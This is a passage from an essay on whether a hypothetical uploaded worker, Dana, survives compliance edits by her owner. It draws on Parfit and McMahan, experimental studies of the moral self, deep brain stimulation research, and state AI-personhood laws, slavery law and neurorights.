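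Replacement would still be a less complete loss than an ordinary death, since someone would remember Dana's friends and might finish what she had started. If survival is a matter of degree, the loss can be too. In *Utilitarianism and Interests*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan explains his account of time-relative interests, in which the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how large the good will be and how strongly she is now linked to the future self who would enjoy it. He developed the idea partly to explain why death seems a smaller misfortune for a fetus than for a young adult, although the fetus loses more years.

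The simplest way to combine the two factors is to multiply them. If Dana has thirty good years ahead, worth 10 points each, and we ignore the ordinary fading of links over time, she would lose 300 points by dying. If an edit leaves her with 80% of her links, her future is worth 240 points to her now, so she has lost 20% as much as she would by dying. If edits leave her with 12%, her future is worth 36 points, and she has lost 88% as much.

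These sums use only part of McMahan's theory. He thinks the links must hold within the same functioning brain matter, so he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to a replica of himself. Anyone who applies his account to uploads must drop that requirement or find an equivalent in the uploads' hardware.

Counting links also ignores how much each one matters to Dana. Parfit thinks the value of partial survival depends on how many links remain and on whether the person regards the changes as good or bad. He would be glad if hypnosis took away his laziness, his fear of flying and all his memories of a wretched life. But if only socialism and Wagner's music gave his life meaning, losing his love for both might be nearly as bad as death. Similarly, curing Dana's panic attacks could change many links and still benefit her greatly, while removing her wish to leave might change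 very few but take away what she was living for.

Parfit quotes a passage from Marcel Proust that fits Dana's fear of becoming content to stay. The narrator dreads a future without the people he loves, but he dreads even more that he will stop minding their absence, which he calls a real death of the self.

McMahan thinks it would be rational for him to fear being tortured even if someone first erased all his memories, beliefs and desires, while his brain stayed conscious. By analogy, Dana has reason to fear that she will suffer after a deep edit, even if few psychological links remain between her and her edited self. This gives her a reason to doubt the owner, who might tell her that whatever happens after the edit will happen to somebody else. Even if the owner were right, the suffering would still be bad.

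A worker's weak interest in her future does not give her owner permission to end or rewrite her. McMahan considers a person who has one day left to live and will spend it lying in bed. Killing him seems seriously wrong even though he loses very little, because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person. The same should hold for a copy of Dana whose owner plans to delete her tonight.

Years later, the edited Dana may have friends she would never otherwise have met and be glad that the edit happened. McMahan thinks that people can reasonably prefer the life they have to a better one they might have had. But derailing an adult's life frustrates strong interests that the adult has at the time, and the edited Dana's later happiness doesn't undo that harm.

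The owner might try to use whichever account of identity is convenient. When someone mentions the contract that Dana signed, the edited analyst is the same woman and must keep to it. When someone mentions the bonus that the owner promised her, that was a different woman. Each answer has a price:

| If the owner says | The owner must also accept |
|---|---|
| She is the same person | The owner has altered her without her consent and still owes her whatever the owner promised before the edit |
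| She is a different person | The owner has ended Dana's life, and the new woman has signed nothing |
| She is partly the same person | The owner is to blame for the part that has gone, and can rely on her old agreements only as far as the owner honours her old claims |
| There is no answer | The owner is still to blame for the changes the owner made |

The last reply doesn't help the owner. On Parfit's view, a question about identity can be empty only because we already know all the other facts. Those facts include that the owner chose which of Dana's desires to remove, did it for money, and knew that she would have refused.

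## How could anyone test whether the person has survived?

After the edits, Dana's oldest friend might insist that the woman on the screen isn't Dana, while the owner insists that she is. Psychologists have studied when people make judgements like the friend's, and doctors have looked for personality changes in patients with electrodes in their brains. Nobody has tested an upload, but this research can suggest what such a test should measure and how far to trust the results.

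### Which changes make someone seem to have gone?

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant in 2049 who needs part of his brain replaced after a car crash. Each participant read one version of the story, in which Jim was unchanged afterwards or had lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed and 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects. It rose to 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and to 4.8, the only average past the neutral point of 4, when he had lost his conscience.

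The same researchers asked 209 people to imagine pills that each remove one trait and leave everything else alone, and to rate how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, desires 40% and memories 39%. Some of the items resemble Dana's edits. Losing one's conscientiousness scored 61%, losing one's industriousness 51%, and no longer wanting to be a doctor 36%. In another experiment, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation along with someone's true self. They picked honesty in 89% of its pairings and assertiveness in fewer than 20%.

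These results suggest that people would see little loss of identity if Dana became less assertive, and much more if she stopped caring whether a payment was honest. An owner might cause both with a single edit. The pill averages are only a rough guide, because removing psychopathy, one of the moral items, is a much larger change than removing the memory of how to ride a bicycle. Jim's story is a fairer comparison, since he loses either all his memories or his whole conscience. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, reports that Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the research in 2025.

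Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real cases. Through online support groups, they recruited 248 people who knew a patient with one of three diseases, mostly as a husband or wife. Frontotemporal dementia can make people dishonest and unfeeling, Alzheimer's disease is best known for damaging memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the patient was still the same person underneath. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

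The researchers also estimated the effect of each symptom with the others held constant. Each additional standard deviation of change in a patient's moral traits was associated with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived change in identity. The figure was 0.15 for problems with language and close to zero for memory loss. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but a sample of 114 may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The same person rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife who already felt that her husband was no longer the same person may have judged his morals more harshly.

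Strohminger and Nichols counted fifteen traits as moral, including obedience, loyalty, duty, honesty and integrity. A compliance edit could raise Dana's obedience and lower her integrity, so a single score for moral change might hide what the owner had done.

People seem to judge themselves in a similar way. In a talk, Molouki (2015) reported that moral changes most disrupted participants' sense that they would still be the same person.

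### Better or worse, according to whom?

The direction of a change, as well as its size, affects whether people think the original person has survived. In 1848 an iron rod went through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, and people who knew him reportedly said that he was "no longer Gage". In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) gave 140 people a version of the story in which either a kind man becomes cruel after the accident or a cruel man becomes kind. They rated the outcome on a scale from 1 (he was the same person with some changes) to 7 (the original man had ceased to exist). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

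Tobia found the same pattern with Parfit's young Russian, who makes his wife promise to hold him to his socialist ideals. Another 140 people read either that story or a reversed one, in which a young man opposed to socialism later wants to give his land to the peasants. The average ratings were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed version. All four averages were below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards saying the man was still the same person whichever way he had changed.

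This could explain why Dana's owner and her friend disagree. The edited analyst will seem like Dana at her best to the owner if the owner thinks patience is an improvement, but like a stranger to the friend if the friend thinks the owner has broken Dana's spirit. People also differ over what counts as an improvement. Peer Community In, which publishes reviews of research, describes a 2014 study by Newman and colleagues in which people tended to believe that other people's true selves had whatever qualities they themselves considered morally or politically good. Lee and Feldman replicated two of its experiments in a large online sample in 2025.

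These judgements could affect what people let an edited worker do. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia describes John, who has given scientists his brain scans and personal memories and may have them destroyed whenever he likes. Brain surgery then changes his character, and he asks for the data to be destroyed. Participants were more willing to let him if he had become kind (2.77 on a scale where 7 meant full disagreement) than if he had become cruel (3.80). Dana's owner might persuade the edited Dana to ask for her unedited file to be deleted, and anyone who thought the edit had improved her might agree too quickly. Tobia's question combined whether John was the same person with whether he could destroy the data, so it's unclear which of these issues participants were judging.

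### A different individual, or a different sort of person?

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued that many experiments on identity had confused numerical identity with similarity. Participants who said that a man was no longer the same person may have meant that he was very unlike his old self, not that he had ceased to exist.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied that similarity can't explain why the direction of a change matters. A kind man who turns cruel changes exactly as much as a cruel man who turns kind, but people are more likely to say that the first man is gone. They think this is because people believe everyone has a good self deep down, which can emerge but can't turn bad. They also suggested that Gage's family meant what they said literally.

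In *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accepted that people believe in a good true self. But they replied that becoming good would then also seem a smaller change, because it would only reveal what was already there, so the effect of direction doesn't show that anyone thinks the cruel man is a new individual. They compared the remark about Gage to saying "I'm just not myself today". They also pointed out that if surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would give the person who woke up a new name and legal identity, which nobody does for a man who turns bad.

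Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested the objection in *One—But Not the Same*. They gave Tobia's story to 301 people and got nearly the same result on his scale, with averages of 3.32 when Phineas became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. They then asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and the two characters who argue about it. They excluded 33 participants who answered three or more. Of the rest, 92% answered "one" when Phineas became cruel and 93% did when he became kind. Participants also agreed that the man after the accident had once had the opposite character.

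Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The Moral Self and Moral Duties*, looked instead at what people would do. They asked 290 people to imagine a mad scientist swapping the brains of a loved one and a stranger. Only one patient could then have a life-saving injection. When the swap left both minds intact, 7% of participants would save neither patient. The share was 5% when both patients had lost their memories, but 23% when both had lost their consciences. If people felt they owed less to the patient with the loved one's brain, they may have doubted that this patient was still the person they loved.

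Another explanation is that someone could believe her brother has survived and still feel less duty to save him once he no longer cares about anybody. Everett and colleagues describe the results as consistent with judgements about identity, not as proof of them. In a second experiment, with 288 people, they asked who would take a patient home to nurse. This time, losing one's conscience disrupted identity no more than losing one's memories or having no mental change at all.

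The counting experiment is the most convincing of these because its question is directly about the number of individuals, so the answers are unlikely to be figurative. It suggests that when Dana's friend says "That isn't Dana", she probably means that the owner has taken away what she loved about Dana. That is a serious accusation, but it isn't evidence that Dana has ceased to exist.

### Asking people who might be uploaded

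People who hope to be revived have more reason than most to think about survival. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people, usually just after legal death, in the hope that someone can revive them later. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues surveyed 22 people who work in the field for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025). They asked, among other things, whether the best possible whole brain emulation would really revive the respondent and continue their experience.

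| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 |
| Lean towards thinking it would | 3 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean towards thinking it would not | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 |

73% at least leaned towards yes and 23% towards no. The sample is small and probably favours optimists, because the researchers recruited it through a conference and their own contacts. Philosophers are less sure about a related case, the teletransporter, which destroys someone and builds a duplicate elsewhere. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40% thought it would kill its user and 35% thought the user would survive.

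The biostasis survey concerns uploading, not editing. Someone might be certain that an upload is the scanned person and still think that she would not survive a deep enough edit. It is also possible to doubt that the scanned person survives uploading but think that the upload can survive any edit.

One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic afterwards. An upload's assurance that she has survived is therefore weak evidence, since it may only repeat what the person scanned already believed. An edited upload's assurance is weaker still, because her owner could have changed that belief.

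### Does brain stimulation change personality?

Doctors have already changed people's behaviour by passing current through parts of their brains. The Dutch patient who had to choose between a clear mind and the ability to move is a dramatic example, but one case can't show how often such changes happen or whether they usually amount to a new personality.

In 2006 Schüpbach and colleagues reported on 29 people with Parkinson's disease, whom they had assessed before deep brain stimulation and 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved better and were less anxious and depressed. But 17 of the 24 couples had conflicts in their marriages, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working before the operation went back to work. Anyone who had looked only at the scores for movement and mood would have missed these difficulties, which came out in long interviews.

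It's hard to know how much of this was a change in personality. Parkinson's disease can affect mood and motivation, and doctors usually reduce a patient's medication after the operation. A marriage may also suffer because a husband who has needed care for years suddenly doesn't, even if his character hasn't changed.

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) thought ethicists had relied far too heavily on this kind of evidence. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number that discussed how stimulation might change a patient's personality, identity or sense of self, but few first-hand studies of whether it did. Many of those studies described only one patient. The three researchers called the discussion a speculative bubble that might need deflating. They did not conclude that patients never change, and they asked for better ways to measure change.

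Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied that the bubble should be deflated but not burst. This seems right, because a shortage of good studies is a reason to doubt any confident claim about whether stimulation changes people. Patients may not raise the question themselves. Tobia mentions interviews by Lipsman and colleagues in which people about to have brain surgery were not worried about its effect on their personality or identity. He suggests they may have seen any change as an improvement.

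The main difficulty in this research is that nobody can observe the same patient over the same two years without the operation, but someone could do almost exactly that with an upload.

### A proposed assessment for an edited upload

No established procedure exists for assessing an edited upload. The one proposed here is based on the evidence above and has not been tried. Its central idea is to start several copies from the file the owner saved just before the edit, edit some of them, and let them all live in similar conditions for a few months. Linssen and Koene's proposed tests for comparing an emulation with the original person could supply some of the questions.

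| What to compare | What a difference can show | Ordinary variation to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Trait scores | Which lasting habits of feeling and acting the edit has changed, and by how much | Mood and tiredness on the day, and slow change with experience |
| Values | Whether she still cares about the same things, in the same order | People reconsider their values after new experiences |
| Memories | Whether she has lost parts of her past | Unedited copies forget things too |
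| Choices in matched situations | Whether she acts differently, whatever she reports about herself | The same person doesn't always make the same choice |
| Judgements by friends and relatives | Whether people who know her notice something the tests left out | Friends differ in what they notice and in what they think of the edit |

Several unedited copies are necessary because they will drift apart. Suppose five unedited copies of Dana score 67, 69, 70, 71 and 73 for assertiveness after three months, while five edited copies score 55, 57, 58, 59 and 61. The averages, 70 and 58, differ by 12 points, which is twice the difference between the highest and lowest unedited copies. The two groups also don't overlap, so the edit has almost certainly made Dana less assertive. A gap of two points could easily be ordinary drift.

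The assessor can use drift between copies to tell whether the edit caused the change. To judge whether the change is large by human standards, the assessor needs to compare it with how much people differ from one another and how much they change over time. If assertiveness scores in the general population have a standard deviation of 15 points, a 12-point fall is 0.8 standard deviations, about twice the average change in the therapy studies. That would be a large change over a few months, but people can change that much over a lifetime.

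The memory tests could mislead on their own, because all three of Dana's edits leave her memories intact and she would pass easily. They would still be valuable after a clumsier edit, or if the owner had secretly reset her. An unedited copy of Dana could write the questions, using details that aren't in any document the owner holds.

The most direct test of a compliance edit is to put edited and unedited copies of the worker in matched situations. Each copy would face the same manager, the same doubtful payment and the same pressure to approve it. If the unedited copies refused in 18 of 20 disputes and the edited ones in 7 of 20, the owner could hardly claim that the edit only relieved boredom. Some of the situations should be unrelated to work, such as a friend asking for help at an inconvenient time.

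Friends should talk to edited and unedited copies without knowing which is which, so that their opinion of the owner doesn't bias their answers. They could rate how much each copy seems like a stranger, as the dementia patients' relatives did, and separately say whether they think it is a changed Dana or somebody else. They should also say what has changed and whether it is for the better. If the friends who dislike the change say that she has gone and those who like it say that she is still there, they are probably disagreeing about the value of the edit rather than her survival.

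The assessor should have no stake in the result and should keep some of the tests secret from the owner, who could otherwise keep adjusting copies until one passed. The trial should also use as few copies as the comparison allows, because each copy is a person who has to agree to the trial, including its staged events, and needs somewhere to live afterwards.

Good results would show that Dana's character and memories were much as they would have been without the edit, but not that she was numerically the same person. Two unedited copies running side by side might match on every test, yet they are two people, and one could be in pain while the other was not. Poor results would not show that Dana had failed to survive either, since she might score very differently at 40 than at 20.

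The assessment could itself affect whether the edited woman is Dana. On Parfit's criterion, running an unedited copy for comparison would be enough to make her someone else, whatever she scored.

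## Would existing law protect an upload?

Even if an assessment proved that Dana's owner had changed her, she could do little with the result unless a court would hear her. Generally only a legal person can sue, own property or be the victim of an assault. If Dana is property, the law protects her owner's interest in her. A hacker who broke into the server and made her more docile would be committing a crime against her owner, but the owner could make the same change because the file is theirs.

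No court has ruled on an upload, so any answer has to start from what judges and legislators have decided about corporations, animals, enslaved people and AI systems.

### Person, property or both?

Dana was a legal person until the scan. The scan destroys the brain, and American law treats someone as dead once her whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, so Dana's house would pass to her heirs. The upload would have to persuade a court either that Dana had never died or that it was a new legal person.

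The usual legal definition of a person would allow a legislature to make Dana one, but wouldn't require it to. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the definition to John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person is a subject of legal rights and duties, and that having either is enough. The definition has no biological requirement, and corporations and ships already count as persons.

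American courts have refused to recognise chimpanzees and elephants as persons. Some judges reasoned that an animal can't bear legal duties, which Liebman finds inconsistent, since infants can't either and still count as persons. This reasoning wouldn't exclude Dana, who can keep a contract, pay damages and understand a criminal charge. But judges have also relied on dictionaries and on the fact that the people who wrote constitutions had humans in mind, so Dana's lawyer would have to argue that having a human mind is enough to make her human in that sense.

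A court could also treat Dana as a person for some purposes and as property for others. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that an enslaved woman named Amy could be guilty under a federal law that forbade "any person" to steal mail. As property she belonged to her owner, but as a person she could be punished for breaking the law. Liebman writes that enslaved people had "all of the burdens of personhood, but none of its benefits". Dana could end up in the same position if a court held her responsible for approving a fraudulent payment and then returned her file to her owner.

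### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Several American states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. Legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on them. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Idaho's and Utah's laws were largely reactions to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, according to Liebman, and Idaho's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that newer bills focus on AI itself. Some of their sponsors cite religious beliefs, and others want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Whether these laws would cover an upload depends on how they define AI, if they define it at all.

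Utah's law would not protect an upload. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any court, legislature or rule-making body in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in "artificial intelligence", inanimate objects, weather, plants or astronomical objects, among other things. Dana's lawyer could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial, because nobody designed it and it came from a woman's brain. The owner's lawyer could reply that a program on a server is an inanimate object, whatever it was copied from. The law also defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Species are groups of organisms, so it would be hard for someone without a body to qualify.

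Utah's law may not survive in its present form. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional, and that legislators have taken over a decision that belongs to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

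The Idaho Legislature's *Prohibition of AI Personhood* (2022) also leaves AI undefined, and it exempts corporations that the state already recognised. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* is milder. It excludes AI and inanimate objects from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes, but Liebman points out that, unlike the laws in Idaho and Utah, it doesn't prohibit anyone from granting personhood.

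Tennessee's law, from April 2026, would be much harder for Dana to avoid. The House passed it by 93 votes to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, the law excludes AI, "a software program" and any type of machine from the meaning of "person". Dana might persuade a judge that she isn't AI, but she is certainly running as software. Orrick, a law firm, says the law also excludes AI from the terms "human being" and "natural person", which FastDemocracy's summary doesn't mention. If Orrick is right, it would be even harder for Dana to argue that she is still a human being in another form.

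The most detailed of these proposals is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computation. Dana's lawyer might try the distinction that Zanichelli and colleagues draw between simulating a mind and emulating one, but a judge would probably think that Dana does both. The bill would then have these effects on her:

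- Ohio would treat her as nonsentient for all legal purposes, whatever any scientist found.
- She could not marry, own anything or manage a company, and whatever she earned would belong to the person responsible for running her.
- Anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" her would count as her owner and would be liable for harm she caused.
- The owner would have to keep control measures over her if her work could affect other people's property, as payroll does.

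Together, the last two provisions would give her owner a legal reason to make a compliance edit. If she refused a payment and a client lost money, the owner would have to pay for the loss and might be negligent for not supervising her better. The drafters wanted companies to take responsibility for their machines, but the same rule would penalize an owner for not interfering with a person.

Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. A similar bill in the Missouri House, the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, takes its definition of AI from a federal statute, which describes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. Dana fits this definition less well than Ohio's because she has objectives of her own, such as leaving. The Missouri bill died when the session ended in 2026, according to Ungovr, a site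 that follows AI law. Oklahoma's House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced another in September.

The Regulatory Review notes that none of these laws and bills expires, provides for scientific review, or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. If someone made an upload in 2060, a Tennessee court would have to apply a definition passed in 2026. The Regulatory Review suggests that lawmakers could add a ten-year limit, or require themselves to reconsider if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Either change would help Dana more than an argument about the meaning of "artificial".

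There are serious arguments against giving AI systems rights. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) warn in *The Rights Monster* that doing so could gradually take power away from humans. They distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights because it is convenient. They argue that a natural person must have a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can have good and bad experiences, and they doubt that current neural networks have one. Their doubt is based on how those networks are built, so it doesn't apply to a faithful copy of a human brain.

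The remedy they recommend, that a natural person should control every AI system, could still harm Dana. If a legislature adopted this rule together with Ohio's definition of AI, the law would require somebody to be in charge of her.

Company law might offer Dana a partial way out. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself, which they regard as a loophole. A friend could set up an ordinary company to buy her file and run it as she wished. She would still be property, but her owner would have no reason to edit her as long as the friend kept control of the company. Her present owner would also have to agree to sell.

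### Dividing personhood into parts

Legal personhood may not be all or nothing. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki points out that the usual definition, which ties personhood to rights, doesn't match how courts behave. Infants are legal persons but have no rights if rights protect choices, while animals are not legal persons but have some rights under cruelty laws if rights protect interests. Kurki concludes that personhood is a bundle of separate elements, none of them necessary or sufficient alone. Liebman's summary divides them into active elements, such as making contracts and being liable for crimes, and passive ones, such as owning property, being a victim in criminal law and not being anyone's property.

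Enslaved people had some of the active elements of legal personhood but almost none of the passive ones, which are what Dana most needs. A legislature could start by making it legally impossible to own her and letting her sue, and decide later whether she can vote or sit on a jury.

In 2025 Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the idea further in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They think there is no underlying fact about who is a person, and that societies should assign whatever package of rights and responsibilities solves the problem at hand. For example, an AI agent could be sued and hold money without anyone having to decide whether it was conscious. This may suit a trading program that has outlived its creator, but it is riskier for Dana, because owners would help decide what problem her package should solve. They might well choose one that let her sign contracts and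 be held responsible but gave her no right to quit.

Bostrom and Shulman offer two principles that would limit this kind of tailoring. The first, already mentioned, is that beings who differ only in how they came to exist have the same moral status. The second is that two beings who function alike and have the same conscious experience also have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Bostrom and Shulman want these principles mainly to prevent digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste".

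They allow for exceptions. Some philosophers think that relationships can raise a being's status, as a family's love may do for a pet. Shelly Kagan thinks that a severely disabled human can have a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that made her came close to producing someone with typical human faculties. Neither exception does much to weaken Dana's claim, because she has human friends and the full abilities of an adult.

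Equal moral status also doesn't require identical laws. If anyone could make ten thousand copies of a loyal voter, elections would be worthless, so Bostrom and Shulman think societies would have to regulate copying or change the rule of one vote per person. They suggest that illegal copies might face limits on their political power. The risk to elections is a good reason to treat voting separately from other rights, but it doesn't justify letting anyone own the copies, since freeing them from an owner gives them no power over other people.

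### If she is a person, is owning her slavery?

If a court accepted Dana as a person, her owner's control over her would fit the definition of slavery in the Slavery Convention of 1926. The convention defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Those powers include buying and selling a person, using her, keeping what her work earns and disposing of her. Dana's owner has all of these powers and can also copy her.

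The words "status or condition" matter because hardly any country now recognises legal title to a person. In 2008 the High Court of Australia heard the case of Wei Tang, who ran a brothel in Melbourne where five Thai women worked to pay off debts of about $45,000 each. Nobody had locked the women up, and they had known what work they were coming to do. A lower court had quashed Tang's slavery convictions, but the High Court restored them under an Australian law based on the 1926 definition. An owner who called Dana a client, or held her file through a hosting agreement, would therefore gain nothing by avoiding the word "property".

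Dana's happiness, which causes difficulty for hedonists and desire theorists, would hardly matter to a charge of enslavement either. In 2002 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia heard the appeal of Dragoljub Kunarac, whom it had convicted of enslaving women and girls during the Bosnian war. The judges ruled that prosecutors need not prove a lack of consent, because enslavement consists in exercising powers of ownership over a person. They listed psychological control and measures to prevent escape among the signs of enslavement. An edit that removed Dana's wish to leave could count as both.

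The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) repeat the ban, stating that no one shall be held in slavery or servitude. Under the last two, governments may not suspend this rule even in an emergency. A supplementary convention of 1956 also covers debt bondage, in which a debtor pledges her own labour but the work doesn't reduce the debt, or has no defined limit. This would rule out some versions of Hanson's debt package. Dana could agree to pay off $100,000 over five years, but an owner could not add the cost of her hardware to the debt every month so that it never shrank.

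In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment provides that "neither slavery nor involuntary servitude" shall exist, except as punishment for a crime. Unlike most of the Constitution, it applies directly to private owners as well as governments, and it would override any state law that allowed someone to own Dana. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court explained that a worker's usual defence against bad hours, pay or treatment is the right to change employers. An employer could undermine that defence without breaking the letter of the rule by removing Dana's wish to leave, since Dana would still be free to go.

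Dana would first have to show that the Thirteenth Amendment covers her. In 2012 lawyers for five orcas at SeaWorld argued that the amendment does not mention persons, so its ban on slavery could cover the whales. A federal judge in California dismissed the case, ruling that only humans can be slaves under the amendment. Dana has a much stronger claim to be human, but a judge who read "human" as a biological term would dismiss her case too.

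The exception for crime could matter if she won. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies of a mind might share responsibility for what one of them did. If courts accepted this, one copy's fraud conviction might expose the other 9,999 to forced labour. Courts now sentence the person who committed the crime, and legislators would have good reason to apply that rule to each copy separately.

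### A right not to have one's mind changed

Suppose Dana wins her freedom, rents space from a hosting company, and then discovers that it has been editing its customers so that they complain less. The company doesn't own her, sell her work or stop her from leaving, so a charge of slavery would probably fail, and she would need a rule against the editing itself.

An upload's lawyer might cite Article 3 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which gives everyone the right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". The article requires free and informed consent in medicine and biology. It also bans eugenic practices aimed at selecting persons, making money from the human body and its parts, and reproductive cloning of human beings. The lawyer might compare these banned practices to selecting docile minds and copying them for profit, but the drafters were writing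 about bodies and embryos.

The Charter has been binding since 2009, but it mainly restrains EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law, rather than companies like the upload's host. The European Convention on Human Rights helps a little more, because its court interprets the right to private life as covering psychological integrity and expects governments to protect people from one another. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), the court ruled against the Dutch government because Dutch criminal law gave no effective protection to a girl with a mental disability whom a man had assaulted. A free upload could similarly complain that her government had no law against editing her, if the court accepted that the Convention's word "everyone" included her.

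Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno thought brain technology called for more specific rights. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), they proposed four: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to use or refuse such technology, and mental privacy protects information about the brain. Their right to mental integrity is narrower than the Charter's wording suggests. It prohibits directly manipulating a person's neural signals without consent in a way that causes physical or psychological harm.

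The last condition would allow many edits. If the company made Dana less easily bored and she felt better for it, her lawyer might be unable to prove any harm. A right to psychological continuity would fill this gap. Ienca and Andorno meant it to protect a person's identity and the coherence of her behaviour from changes that others make without her consent, even harmless ones. Of all the rights discussed here, it comes closest to forbidding a compliance edit in itself. It would not forbid the speech that an owner had rehearsed on five hundred copies, because a speech doesn't act directly on the brain.

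Critics object that rights like the right to psychological continuity are vague, and this one's name can mislead. In Parfit's sense, Dana remains psychologically continuous through twenty daily edits that leave only 12% of her original links, so a judge who read the right that way would allow all twenty. Ienca and Andorno mean something closer to what DeGrazia calls narrative identity, but a court using that reading would have to decide how much a person's sense of herself must change before the right is violated. Advertising, a new job and a bad marriage can all change a person's sense of herself. The right is workable only because it concerns direct interference with the brain without consent, and a court that has established such interference may not need to measure continuity at all.

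The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argues that the new rights are also largely redundant. In *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022), he criticized their supporters for treating the brain as more special than it is and for neglecting existing law, such as the right to freedom of thought. He also warned that adding rights too freely could devalue them all. Freedom of thought is strong where it applies, since governments may never restrict what someone privately believes. It would plainly apply if an owner deleted Dana's belief that people should be free to quit. It is less clear that boredom or assertiveness counts as a thought. So Bublitz's criticism is convincing for edits to beliefs, but leaves some doubt about edits to traits, which an owner would find most useful.

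### Chile's constitution and UNESCO's recommendation

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. It amended an article that already guaranteed physical and psychological integrity. The new text requires science and technology to serve people and respect that integrity. It also requires legislators to regulate how technology is used on people and, in particular, to protect brain activity "and the information that comes from it."

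Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, complained that the American company Emotiv was keeping his data from a headset he had bought, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized the data before using it for research. The judges ruled unanimously that research required his specific consent. They ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

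Applied to uploading, this ruling could protect the scan subject instead of the upload. Dana's file is information from a brain, so the scan subject, while alive, would have a strong claim to decide who may keep it and what they may do with it. But the remedy Girardi won was deletion, and if the file is already running, deleting it would end the upload's life to protect the scan subject's privacy. A court could take that harm to the upload into account only if it first recognised her as a person in her own right.

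In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It covers devices and procedures, including software, that directly measure or influence the nervous system. UNESCO asks governments to require informed consent and to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It advises against non-therapeutic use on children and against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The advice on monitoring employees is the closest any of these documents comes to addressing an employer like Dana's. But the recommendation isn't binding, and it was written with people who have nervous systems in mind, not uploads.

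| Rule | What it would forbid | Does it reach uploads? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, Utah and Tennessee laws | Treating AI as a legal person (in Tennessee, wherever a statute uses "person") | Tennessee's almost certainly; the others probably |
| North Dakota law | Reading "person" in the state's statutes to include AI | Probably |
| Ohio's House Bill 469 (not passed in April 2026) | Recognising AI as sentient, or letting it own property | Yes, on its present wording |
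| Slavery Convention, 1926 | Exercising any power of ownership over a person, contented or not | Only if an upload is a person |
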